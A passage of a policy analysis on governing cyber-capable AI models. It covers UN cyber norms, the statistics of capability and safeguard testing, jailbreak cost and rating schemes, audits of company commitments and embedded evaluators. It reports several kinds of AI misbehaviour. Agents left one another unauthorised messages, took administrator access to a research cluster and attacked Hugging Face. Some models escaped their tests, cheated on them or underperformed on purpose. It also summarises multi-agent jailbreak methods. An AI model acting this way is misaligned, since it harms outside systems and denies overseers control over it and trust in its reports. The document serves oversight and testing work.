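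Unlike a voluntary norm, a treaty could still require every party to pass laws governing its developers. The UN adopted a cybercrime convention in December 2024, so binding agreement on related subjects is possible. According to CircleID, that convention relies on cooperation between governments, which limits it when a government protects the criminals. An AI treaty would have an advantage here because most frontier developers are registered companies with known offices, though checking what happens inside those companies would be its hardest problem.

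### Can the Global Mechanism settle the dispute?

The Global Mechanism takes all its decisions by consensus. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* calls this a de facto veto for every state, and notes that the new forum has inherited the old division over binding rules. The United States told the plenary that the forum would succeed by building on existing agreement, "not by searching for gaps that do not exist". As long as the United States holds that position, the forum cannot adopt a new norm on AI models.

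The forum also struggles to get input from the people who know most about these models. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, report that governments blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, including cybersecurity companies. Russia objected to 43, telling the plenary that these organisations engaged in political propaganda or made unfounded accusations about who was behind attacks. EU members objected to one Russian security firm, citing links to Russian intelligence, and published their reasons.

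Two thematic groups were due to begin more detailed work at meetings that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled for 7–11 December. One covers specific security challenges and the other helps states build their capacity. The African Union asked the first group to give priority to AI, along with infrastructure protection and international law. Canada and Britain maintain that organisations blocked from the plenary may attend the groups because they are informal, while China and Iran want the plenary's admission rules to apply. The dispute could determine whether developers and security researchers can explain to diplomats how an AI agent escapes from a test.

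The groups could make progress without adopting a new norm. States have a draft checklist of practical actions for implementing the eleven norms, and many want to develop it further. They could add to it that a state should:

- ask its developers to test a model's cyber abilities before they publish its weights, under norm (i);
- act on a warning that someone is using a model hosted on its territory to attack another country, under norm (c);
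- encourage developers to report flaws that their models find, with enough detail and time for a repair, under norm (j);
- use the UN's contact directory when a company's agent breaks into a system abroad, under norms (b) and (h).

This would answer some of the questions about interpretation and give critics a more specific standard to cite, but it would not make any of the actions compulsory. Even the checklist is disputed. Iran wants it discussed only alongside new norms, and Israel wants to reconsider the draft carefully.

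The forum may also give AI less attention than the subject deserves. New Zealand's concern about duplication is reasonable, since other UN bodies discuss AI governance and military AI. These discussions can influence one another. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, examines what future talks on military AI could learn from the cyber norms. But an agent that escapes a civilian company's control is neither a military weapon nor a state's cyber operation, so each forum could reasonably leave it to another.

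### A possible model: the Pall Mall Process

Governments that do not want to wait for consensus could follow the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France started in 2024 to address the trade in commercial hacking tools, including spyware. In April 2025 more than 20 states endorsed a voluntary code of practice based on accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. The code covers governments both as regulators and as customers of the companies that sell these tools. Governments can, for example, control exports, refuse to buy from irresponsible sellers and supervise their own agencies' use of the tools.

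The code shows how a group of states can turn a few words in a UN norm into more specific commitments. Under norm (i), states should seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools, and the code describes what a government might do about one kind of tool. At the July plenary, Greece praised the process for seeking agreement on the responsible development, distribution and use of such capabilities.

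Some of the code may already apply to AI. A specialised model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber is arguably a commercial hacking tool. If so, governments that have endorsed the code should consider how the seller vets its customers and whether their own agencies use the model lawfully. General models with strong cyber abilities fit the code less well, because customers buy them mostly for other purposes.

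Governments could sign a similar code for AI models, agreeing to buy cyber-capable models only from developers that isolate their high-risk tests, report escapes and warn the victims. This would extend expectations to private companies without a treaty or a new UN norm. But governments would have less influence over AI developers than over spyware vendors, because they are the main customers for spyware. A large AI company has many other customers, and a developer that gives its weights away may have no government contracts to lose.

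The Pall Mall Process avoids the UN's veto by leaving out governments that do not want to join. The first supporters of its code did not include Russia, China or Israel, which is home to some of the best-known spyware makers. An AI code without China would not cover the developers of the leading open-weight models. Brazil objects to such initiatives in principle. It told the plenary that many processes outside the UN were trying to shape state behaviour, and that any new norms should come from the Global Mechanism, where every country has a say. A code that began with a small group would therefore need a way for other governments to help revise it, or they might treat it as the founders' rules and ignore it.

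## Can a model's cyber abilities and safeguards be measured well enough to check a promise?

Any code for cyber-capable models, whether governments agree on it inside or outside the UN, will depend on someone being able to check what developers say about their models. A developer will usually claim either that its model is below a capability threshold and so needs no extra safeguards, or that the model is dangerous but its safeguards will stop people from misusing it.

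These claims need almost opposite tests. To check a model's ability, a tester removes the safeguards, supplies good tools and tries to get the best possible performance. The safeguards have to be tested on the finished product, with the tester trying to get past them while every filter is switched on. If a developer shares only the public version, outsiders cannot check whether the model is below a threshold, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it.

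Both are also claims that something will not happen. A single successful attempt can disprove them, but failed attempts, however many, only make them more likely to be true.

### Three kinds of test

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) notes that evaluations differ greatly in the resources they require and in how much they prove. Isolated tasks require the fewest resources. A tester gives the model one problem, such as a capture-the-flag exercise or a program with a known flaw, and software checks the answer. The tester can run hundreds of these tasks in a day and give every model the same set. High scores show that a model has particular skills, but not that it can combine them in a real intrusion, which requires choosing a route, recovering from mistakes and remembering what it has learned over many hours.

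Simulated networks test that combination. A model that takes over a network has completed every necessary step, so a success is strong evidence. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that gets through 22 of 32 steps might finish with a little human help. Testers should therefore report how far each run got. The networks take months to build, so testers have only a few. A result may therefore depend on a quirk of one network, such as the router mistake that helped the models in AISI's Zero Energy range.

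Many thresholds concern how much a model helps a person, which neither kind of test measures. A controlled trial with human volunteers can measure this, and it also shows what other tests miss, such as whether a novice can follow the model's advice or notice its errors.

Such trials need a lot of people. Suppose that 20% of novices can complete a task with ordinary tools and 40% can with the model. Researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A smaller trial could easily find no significant difference, and a developer might present that as evidence of safety. Testing volunteers for an afternoon also tells us little about what a criminal could do with the model over several months.

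### What ten runs can prove

Mythos Preview finished AISI's corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts, an observed success rate of 30%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is very wide, from 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, ten attempts would produce three or more successes about one time in 40. If it were 65%, they would produce three or fewer about one time in 40.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same range in 2 of 10 attempts. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence that such abilities have already spread beyond one developer. The result is good evidence of that spread, but it does not show which model is better.

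| Result | True success rates that remain plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, corporate range: 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview, corporate range: 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, same range: 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy: 12 of 12 | 78% or more |
| Any model: 0 of 10 | 26% or less |
| Any model: 0 of 59 | 5% or less |

Even the jump from 3 to 6 successes between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints could be luck. If each checkpoint had a 50% chance of finishing the range on any attempt, a gap of three or more would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. AISI had better evidence of improvement from a second range, which the newer checkpoint finished and no earlier model had.

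The last two rows matter most for a promise to stay below a threshold. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each run, it fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^10. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%, so a tester who sees ten failures cannot rule out a model that succeeds one time in four. At the same 5% cutoff, ruling out a 5% success rate takes 59 runs without a success, because 0.95^59 is just below 0.05, and ruling out a 1% rate takes 299.

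By the same arithmetic, an attacker who has a 5% chance of success per attempt with such a model, and can make 59 independent attempts, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. On a well-defended network, an early failure might raise the alarm and end the attack, but an attacker targeting thousands of poorly monitored networks can move on to the next one.

A strict test can also fail a model that should pass. A model with a true rate of 1% would succeed at least once in 59 runs about 45% of the time. The tester could instead allow one success in 93 runs, which still rules out a 5% rate and lets the 1% model pass about three times in four. The tester and the developer have to agree on the rule beforehand. Otherwise the developer could repeat the test until it got a favourable result and report only that one.

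They would also have to agree on the success rate, because none of the cyber thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected from its members gives a number, although Meta's second level requires "reliable" exploitation. A model that takes over a hardened network once in 59 attempts has clearly shown the ability, but people could still disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

### What fits into 30 days

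The American framework gives the government up to 30 days with a model. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so 59 consecutive runs would take 38 days. A tester could finish in a few days by using several copies of the network at once. At the median of $168 a run, the computing would cost about $10,000, though a failing model could cost more because it might keep trying until its budget ran out.

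A well-prepared tester can therefore manage the number of runs. Other work is harder to speed up. Testers need time to learn which prompts and tools bring out a new model's full ability, and to read what it did in runs that failed in unexpected ways. Recruiting for and running a trial with 160 people would probably take more than a month. If the developer delivers an improved version on day 20, the earlier clean runs no longer count towards the 59 needed for the model that customers will get.

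More runs also reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. Fifty-nine failures on one simulated network show that the model rarely succeeds there with those tools and instructions, but not how it would perform on a different network or with a better method. An evaluator with 30 days might learn more by dividing the runs among several networks, even though it would be less certain about each one.

### Scoring the safeguards

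Tests of safeguards can produce thousands of answers, so testers often ask another language model to judge them. Riegler and colleagues show that this can go badly wrong. They used five copies of a small model with 1.2 billion parameters to attack two older commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each copy had its own strategy, such as role play or gradual escalation. The copies shared a memory of successful attacks, and over 15 rounds they combined and altered the best ones. They attacked each target 225 times, trying to get instructions for explosives, a phishing email or help breaking into a computer.

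Claude and GPT-4o judged each other's answers. By these scores, the attacks compromised GPT-4o 60.9% of the time and Claude 40%. One of the researchers then read every answer that had been counted as a success, looking for concrete steps that someone could follow to cause harm. GPT-4o had given such steps in 103 answers, or 45.8% of all attacks, and Claude had given none. GPT-4o had often wrongly scored Claude's neatly structured refusals as compliance.

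The zero is uncertain because one person read each answer once and kept no record of the individual decisions. Three automated graders using a published scoring guide judged that between 1.9% and 11.6% of the Claude answers they scored were harmful. All three still rated GPT-4o as worse, so the difference between the two models seems real. Newer models have replaced both of those tested, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, and only one of the three tasks was hacking.

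A norm that sets a pass mark can mislead buyers. A buyer who rejected any model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have turned down both models and missed the large difference between them. Tests can also make models look safer than they are. Riegler and colleagues cite research on small models that looked safe in simple tests but were very vulnerable to tailored attacks. A norm could require people to read a random sample of answers, including those the automated judge counted as refusals.

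FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI security, measures safeguards by the cost of breaking them. Its researchers combined more than 60 publicly known jailbreak techniques to search for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding one cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a figure of $24 for Grok on cyber requests alone. The same search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost for those models is above $14,200.

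The cost of bypassing a model's safeguards is more informative than its refusal rate because attackers can try again. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Classifiers and account monitoring should catch some of these attempts, but the refusal rate does not show how many.

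FAR.AI's result for the two stronger models is still only a lower bound. It made 1,000 random attacks on each model and none succeeded, which means that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks would work. But attackers do not choose at random. On Grok, the 1,000 random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 attacks that experts helped design produced 385. A more skilled team, or one that invented a new technique, might break a model that passed every test, so FAR.AI presents its standard for safeguards as a minimum.

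### The model or the system around it

Most promises name a model, but people use models inside a harness, the software that supplies instructions, tools and memory. In their other experiment, Riegler and colleagues tried to separate the two. They wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws and some harmless code meant to look suspicious. They built a harness around a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The harness searched the code for known dangerous patterns, fed the program test inputs the researchers had prepared by hand, and used a standard tool to detect memory errors as the program ran.

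This system found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop. When the researchers removed the hand-made parts, the model alone pointed to the right line of code for two flaws and correctly named the type of only one. It produced no input that crashed the program, so it scored zero out of nine by crash verification.

The score of nine out of nine is not a fair measure by itself, as the researchers admit, because they had improved the harness over five versions using the same nine flaws. An early version reported a perfect score because it was reading the answers from comments in the code. The gap between the two scores is more meaningful. It shows that conventional software produced nearly all of the result, so a report that credited the model would have been badly wrong.

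A test of one small model on one artificial program cannot show how much a harness adds to a frontier model. For evidence about stronger models, Riegler and colleagues point to another project, AgentFlow. On a set of 89 computer tasks, the same model's success rate ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness. AgentFlow's automated search for better harnesses also helped an open-weight model find ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser, including two critical sandbox escapes. That search ran for a week on 192 high-memory GPUs.

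The model also matters a great deal. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Riegler and colleagues argue that a score measures a model and a harness together, and they do not claim that harnesses matter more than models. They accept that restricting a dangerous model can be sensible, because its developer cannot know what others will be able to do with it.

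This creates a gap in any norm that requires testing a model only before release. A developer could test a model, release it, and later add a much better harness without changing the weights. The product might then cross a threshold that the model was below when tested, and the norm would not require another test. OpenAI's definition of Critical partly covers this case by referring to a "tool-augmented model", but it does not say which tools. A better norm would require a new test whenever a developer substantially improves the tools it offers with a model.

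Other companies also build harnesses, and the law has no clear role for them. Under European Commission guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Building a harness uses no training compute, so it doesn't make a company the provider. Riegler and colleagues want whoever controls the system to assess it, and would apply this duty to evaluators, integrators and buyers who produce or rely on capability figures. Criminals would ignore such a duty, but a voluntary norm could at least include a request that legitimate harness builders report what the model contributes and what their own software adds.

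### Why a good result may not last

A developer's own test gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities, as OpenAI's framework acknowledges. Riegler and colleagues think developers should publish their results as lower bounds and disclose the test conditions. A report that a model failed 59 times is much more informative if readers know the model's budget, its tools and whether its safeguards were off.

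Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, and some can deliberately perform below their ability.

A score can also be too high if the model found a way to pass without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the security company Gray Swan measured this kind of cheating in 25 scenarios and found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Testers can reduce the problem by checking an attack's effect directly, for example by running the model's exploit on a fresh copy of the target.

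Even an accurate test result describes the product only as it was on the day of the test. Anthropic says it can adjust the "safety margin" of Fable 5's classifiers, which determines how many harmless requests they block in order to catch more of the dangerous ones. It also says the classifiers may change as it learns from their use. A checker could use a cryptographic hash to confirm that the weights had not changed, but this would not reveal a change to the classifiers. Developers would have to keep a dated record of both the weights and the classifiers.

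OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one way to deal with such changes. The company re-evaluates models and safeguards at each stage, from research to internal use to public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. An outside checker would need similar stages, plus a rule for changes made after release.

Another problem is that some tests are saturated, meaning the best models get every task right, as Astra did on ExploitBench. A perfect score can still show that a model has reached a threshold, but not that it is below the next one. The Frontier Model Forum suggests comparing a new model with a reference model to see whether it is materially more capable, but this works only while the tests are hard enough to separate the two.

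### Rating a safeguard failure

When Amazon reported a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe its severity. Anthropic argued that the flaws it exposed were simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government restored access after researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong", according to Riegler and colleagues. This judgment covered the safeguards as a whole and did not establish how much the jailbreak had added to an attacker's abilities.

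In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework to provide a common scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from zero to three.

| Score | Zero | Three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Adds nothing to what existing models or tools can do | The model performs about as well as it would without safeguards |
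| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continual guidance from an expert | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of money, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores for capability gain and scope measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the rating. For example, a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic might score zero for gain because criminals can already buy that service. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a zero can still be harmful, and that developers should still handle it through their ordinary policies.

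A shared scale would let outsiders compare jailbreaks of models from different companies. They could distinguish a narrow trick that takes an expert a week from a public prompt that unlocks many kinds of attack, even if both developers called the problem "limited". Business Standard reports that the framework should also help organisations decide which failures to fix first. But the framework rates each known jailbreak, not the model's safeguards as a whole. A model with one critical jailbreak may be safer than a model that nobody has tested, so buyers would also need results like FAR.AI's, which show how hard testers looked for jailbreaks.

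Comparisons over time are harder because the baseline changes. Anthropic illustrated this in July with a similar draft scale, using Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe. Today the same result would score zero because every scanner detects it. This makes sense for setting priorities, but a jailbreak's rating could fall simply because someone published a capable open-weight model, even if the developer's safeguards had not improved. Each rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the raters used for comparison.

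Outsiders may also struggle to assign the most important score. To give a three for capability gain, a rater has to know how the model performs without safeguards, and usually only the developer and a few trusted testers have access to a version without them. A developer could share that version's results on a standard set of tasks, so that researchers could compare them with the results they get from the jailbroken model.

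The framework is effectively still a draft. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the ratings before then. The Forum's six member firms do not include xAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the easiest model to break in FAR.AI's tests, or the Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models. Researchers can still use the scale on those companies' models.

A common scale might also reduce arguments between developers and the people who report jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI companies dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetables for fixing it and do not guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, so he has an interest in better treatment for testers, but software companies had similar disputes with security researchers before disclosure deadlines became normal. A norm could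 set a deadline for each rating, such as a few days for a critical jailbreak and longer for a minor one, and let the researcher publish a general warning if the developer missed it.

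## Have companies kept their promises, and who can check them?

Simulated networks and jailbreak ratings can test a model, but many promises concern what a company does, such as how it guards its weights or isolates its experiments. The most systematic record of whether companies kept such promises covers their 2023 commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 signatories and found public evidence for only 53% of the promised actions on average.

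### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits which employees can access its model weights. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. A company earned a point only if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers did not count press reports, leaks or outside analysis.

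OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which signed only in July 2024, scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The seven companies that signed first scored much higher than the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, their high scores partly reflect what they would have done anyway.

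Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, which matters a great deal when a stolen model could be used for hacking. The average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The study elsewhere gives 22.9%, which cannot be right. With eleven zeros and no company above two points out of three, the average could be at most 21%.) A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because firms have good reason not to describe their defences. Meta, which scored zero, was also giving away the weights of its main models. But each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping a thief.

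Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered all the risks named in the commitments, including cyber capabilities. They were also the only two to earn the point for sharing information with the government. They earned it by signing testing agreements with the centre now called CAISI, so the point doesn't show what information they shared.

Other points were too easy to earn. Fourteen companies received full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Without that commitment, the average score falls to about 47%. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their decisions, but two people who each awarded half the points at random would agree half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague promises, such as the one to "empower" trust and safety teams.

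The study therefore measures what companies disclose. A company could keep its promises without publishing anything about them, or fail to follow an excellent policy it has published. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest scorers, later broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The 2023 commitments did not cover containment, so the breaches did not violate them, but nobody could have found the problem by reading the companies' documents.

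In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories directly about their commitments, and six replied. It found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information and reporting to the public. Wang and colleagues say their own findings largely agree with this.

One promise made in Seoul in 2024 was easier to check. Companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and anyone could see that some signatories missed the date. Checking whether a company follows its framework is much harder. Ratings such as SaferAI's rely largely on what companies publish, so they share the main weakness of the White House study.

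### What each kind of check can see

An outsider who wants to know more than a company publishes has several options, and each depends on someone's cooperation.

| Check | What the checker sees | Who pays | What stays secret | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | What the company chooses to write | The company | Raw results, logs and security details | The company leaves out bad news |
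| External audit | Records and controls within an agreed scope | Usually the company | Often the audit report itself | The auditor wants to be hired again, or checks against a weak standard |
| Embedded evaluators | Unreleased models, internal systems and daily work | The company or the evaluator's donors | Trade secrets and customer data | The company narrows the access or redacts the findings |
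| Access to logs and staff | What models did and what employees knew | Whoever pays the auditor or evaluator | Legal advice and users' data | Logs have gaps, or staff are afraid to talk |
| Protected whistleblowers | Whatever an employee comes across | The employee bears most of the cost | Anything the law does not let them disclose | Nobody recognises the problem, or nobody dares to report it |

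Published reports cost the least and reach the most people. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they did to meet it. If a company separated new measures from those it already had, its report would also show whether the promise had changed anything. But the company writes the report, so readers have to trust the company about whatever they cannot test.

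An external audit replaces some of the trust in the company with an outsider's judgement. The auditor typically agrees a scope with the company, reads its written rules, samples records to see whether staff followed them, and tests some of the controls. For a cyber-capable model, one test could be to try to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated training environment. The obvious weakness is that the company chooses and pays the auditor. Financial auditing had the same problem. After the accounting scandal at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but no such body inspects AI auditors.

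### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an agreement that relies heavily on such audits. Press accounts call it either the White House Accord on Super Intelligence or the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the second name as the subtitle of the first.

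The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four layers of control they promised:

- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems;
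- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

This covers training, the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, as well as release. It also lets outsiders bypass a company's management, because the auditor reports to directors who should not be running the project.

However, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. Suppose one developer plans to cut its training runs off from the internet and another plans only to log their traffic. If the first leaves a gap, the auditor should report a failure, but the second could pass with a much weaker system. An auditor can judge the strength of the controls only against a common standard, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to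 develop one.

PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments and finance, points out that the accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. A company could therefore fail its audit, tell its board, and truthfully tell the public only that it had hired an auditor. Customers and rivals would not learn about the failure, so its reputation would not suffer.

The accord originally had no deadlines either. The administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" for the board committee to have met.

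These dates are an improvement because outsiders can now check on 1 January whether each company has named an auditor. But companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may have nothing definite to check for the first few weeks. Each company also appears to be setting its own minimum standards. A bank supervisor can do more. PYMNTS notes that the European Central Bank (ECB) gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks, and the ECB has legal powers over banks that do not answer.

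### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor who visits once a year, or an evaluator who receives only the finished model, would probably have missed the unauthorised messages that OpenAI's agents left one another in May. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version is not enough. A model may do serious harm inside the company long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which are not part of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo's business is evaluating models, and it was seeking an embedded role when it made this argument, but the Hugging Face attack supports the argument because the models involved were never intended for release.

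Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September to bring outside evaluators into the company and give them access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express based on unnamed sources, says that in private negotiations as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full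 text of reports. By 8 October, one source said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

A week later Anthropic announced terms much closer to its pledge. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and publish reasoned conclusions instead. Anthropic wants them to be independent, including by holding no equity in the company they assess.

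METR, the research non-profit that measures time horizons, was the first to receive this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, desks in the office and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR concludes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

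Anthropic gives employee-like access only to the top of its three tiers of evaluators. Those in the middle tier receive some internal information and may publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions. Those in the lowest tier work on narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started there by reviewing the biological and chemical chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Starting a new partner on limited terms is reasonable, but readers should know which tier a report comes from, because a report that needed the company's approval is much weaker evidence of good conduct.

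METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Withholding customer data protects users, but it also prevents METR from fully checking Anthropic's trusted access programme for cyber-capable models, which depends on the company noticing when an approved user attacks someone else's system. METR can examine the rules and tools for detecting such attacks but cannot search the traffic for cases that Anthropic missed. Anthropic could narrow this gap by giving evaluators anonymised records or letting them plant simulated attacks to test its monitoring.

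OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Reuters said the companies were considering banning evaluators from working for two competitors at once, but METR has signed with both companies, so any such ban must apply only to individual staff. Having the same organisation inside both companies should make their practices easier to compare.

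Apollo's part of the work shows what an embedded assessment involves. Six people will spend four months examining four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide unreleased models and earlier saved versions, training data, records of flagged behaviour and conversations with its researchers. On any reasonable definition, the third claim would have been false in the summer of 2026. An evaluator with the training records might have found the agents' messages before the attack.

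Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This rule guards against rumours and misunderstandings, but it makes an employee's account of a private decision hard to use, since there may be no document to support it.

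The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of "employee-level access". OpenAI gives each assessor "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what the assessment needs, whereas employees do not have to justify every request in advance. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting the White House accord, which asks for less, and did not mention the pledge. The criticism seems fair, although OpenAI calls this a first phase and could still widen the access. An outsider could notice the shortfall because "employee-level access" is a specific promise, unlike "robust controls".

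Staffing is another limit. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. Krell expects that METR's staff will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and that anything they don't get to will go unreviewed.

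Anthropic's search, which found three breaches in more than 141,000 test runs, suggests he is right about reading by hand. A team that read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of the three. It would have needed to read about 89,000 to have a 95% chance. Evaluators therefore need to run automated searches across all the logs and read what the searches flag. They can also concentrate on a few important claims, as Apollo plans to do.

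### Logs, staff and whistleblowers

Logs show what a model did, whatever its developer believed at the time. For checking a containment promise, the useful logs are those of an agent's commands, written reasoning and network traffic. An evaluator must first check that they are complete, because a developer may not log every system and a capable agent might alter the records. In July, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A developer can reduce the risk of tampering by copying its logs to a separate system that the agents cannot change. Evaluators can also compare the developer's logs with a victim's. Hugging Face's independent reconstruction of the attack against it would have allowed such a comparison.

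Staff can explain what the logs don't record, such as who saw a warning and why nobody acted on it. On 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview employees in private. Privacy matters because employees have a strong reason to be careful if their manager is in the room or will read the notes. Even with private interviews, evaluators learn only from the people they think to interview.

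Whistleblowers can come forward without being asked, and whistleblowing is the only check in the table that a company cannot schedule or limit by contract, at least where the law protects the employee. Companies have still tried to limit it. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

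General whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, so they offer little protection to an employee who reports that their company broke a voluntary norm. A California law that took effect in January 2026 goes further. It bars frontier developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law might not protect a network engineer who notices strange traffic, because safety is not that engineer's job.

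Even good whistleblower protection might not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because there are no reports that anyone silenced the OpenAI team that saw the agents' messages in May. Whistleblowers are more useful when managers know about a problem and choose to ignore or hide it.

### Can the FTC hold a company to its word?

Some supporters of the accord argue that companies can be penalized for breaking it, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. The Cato Institute thinks this could give the government "enough teeth" to punish a developer that breaks a public promise, while keeping the flexibility of self-regulation.

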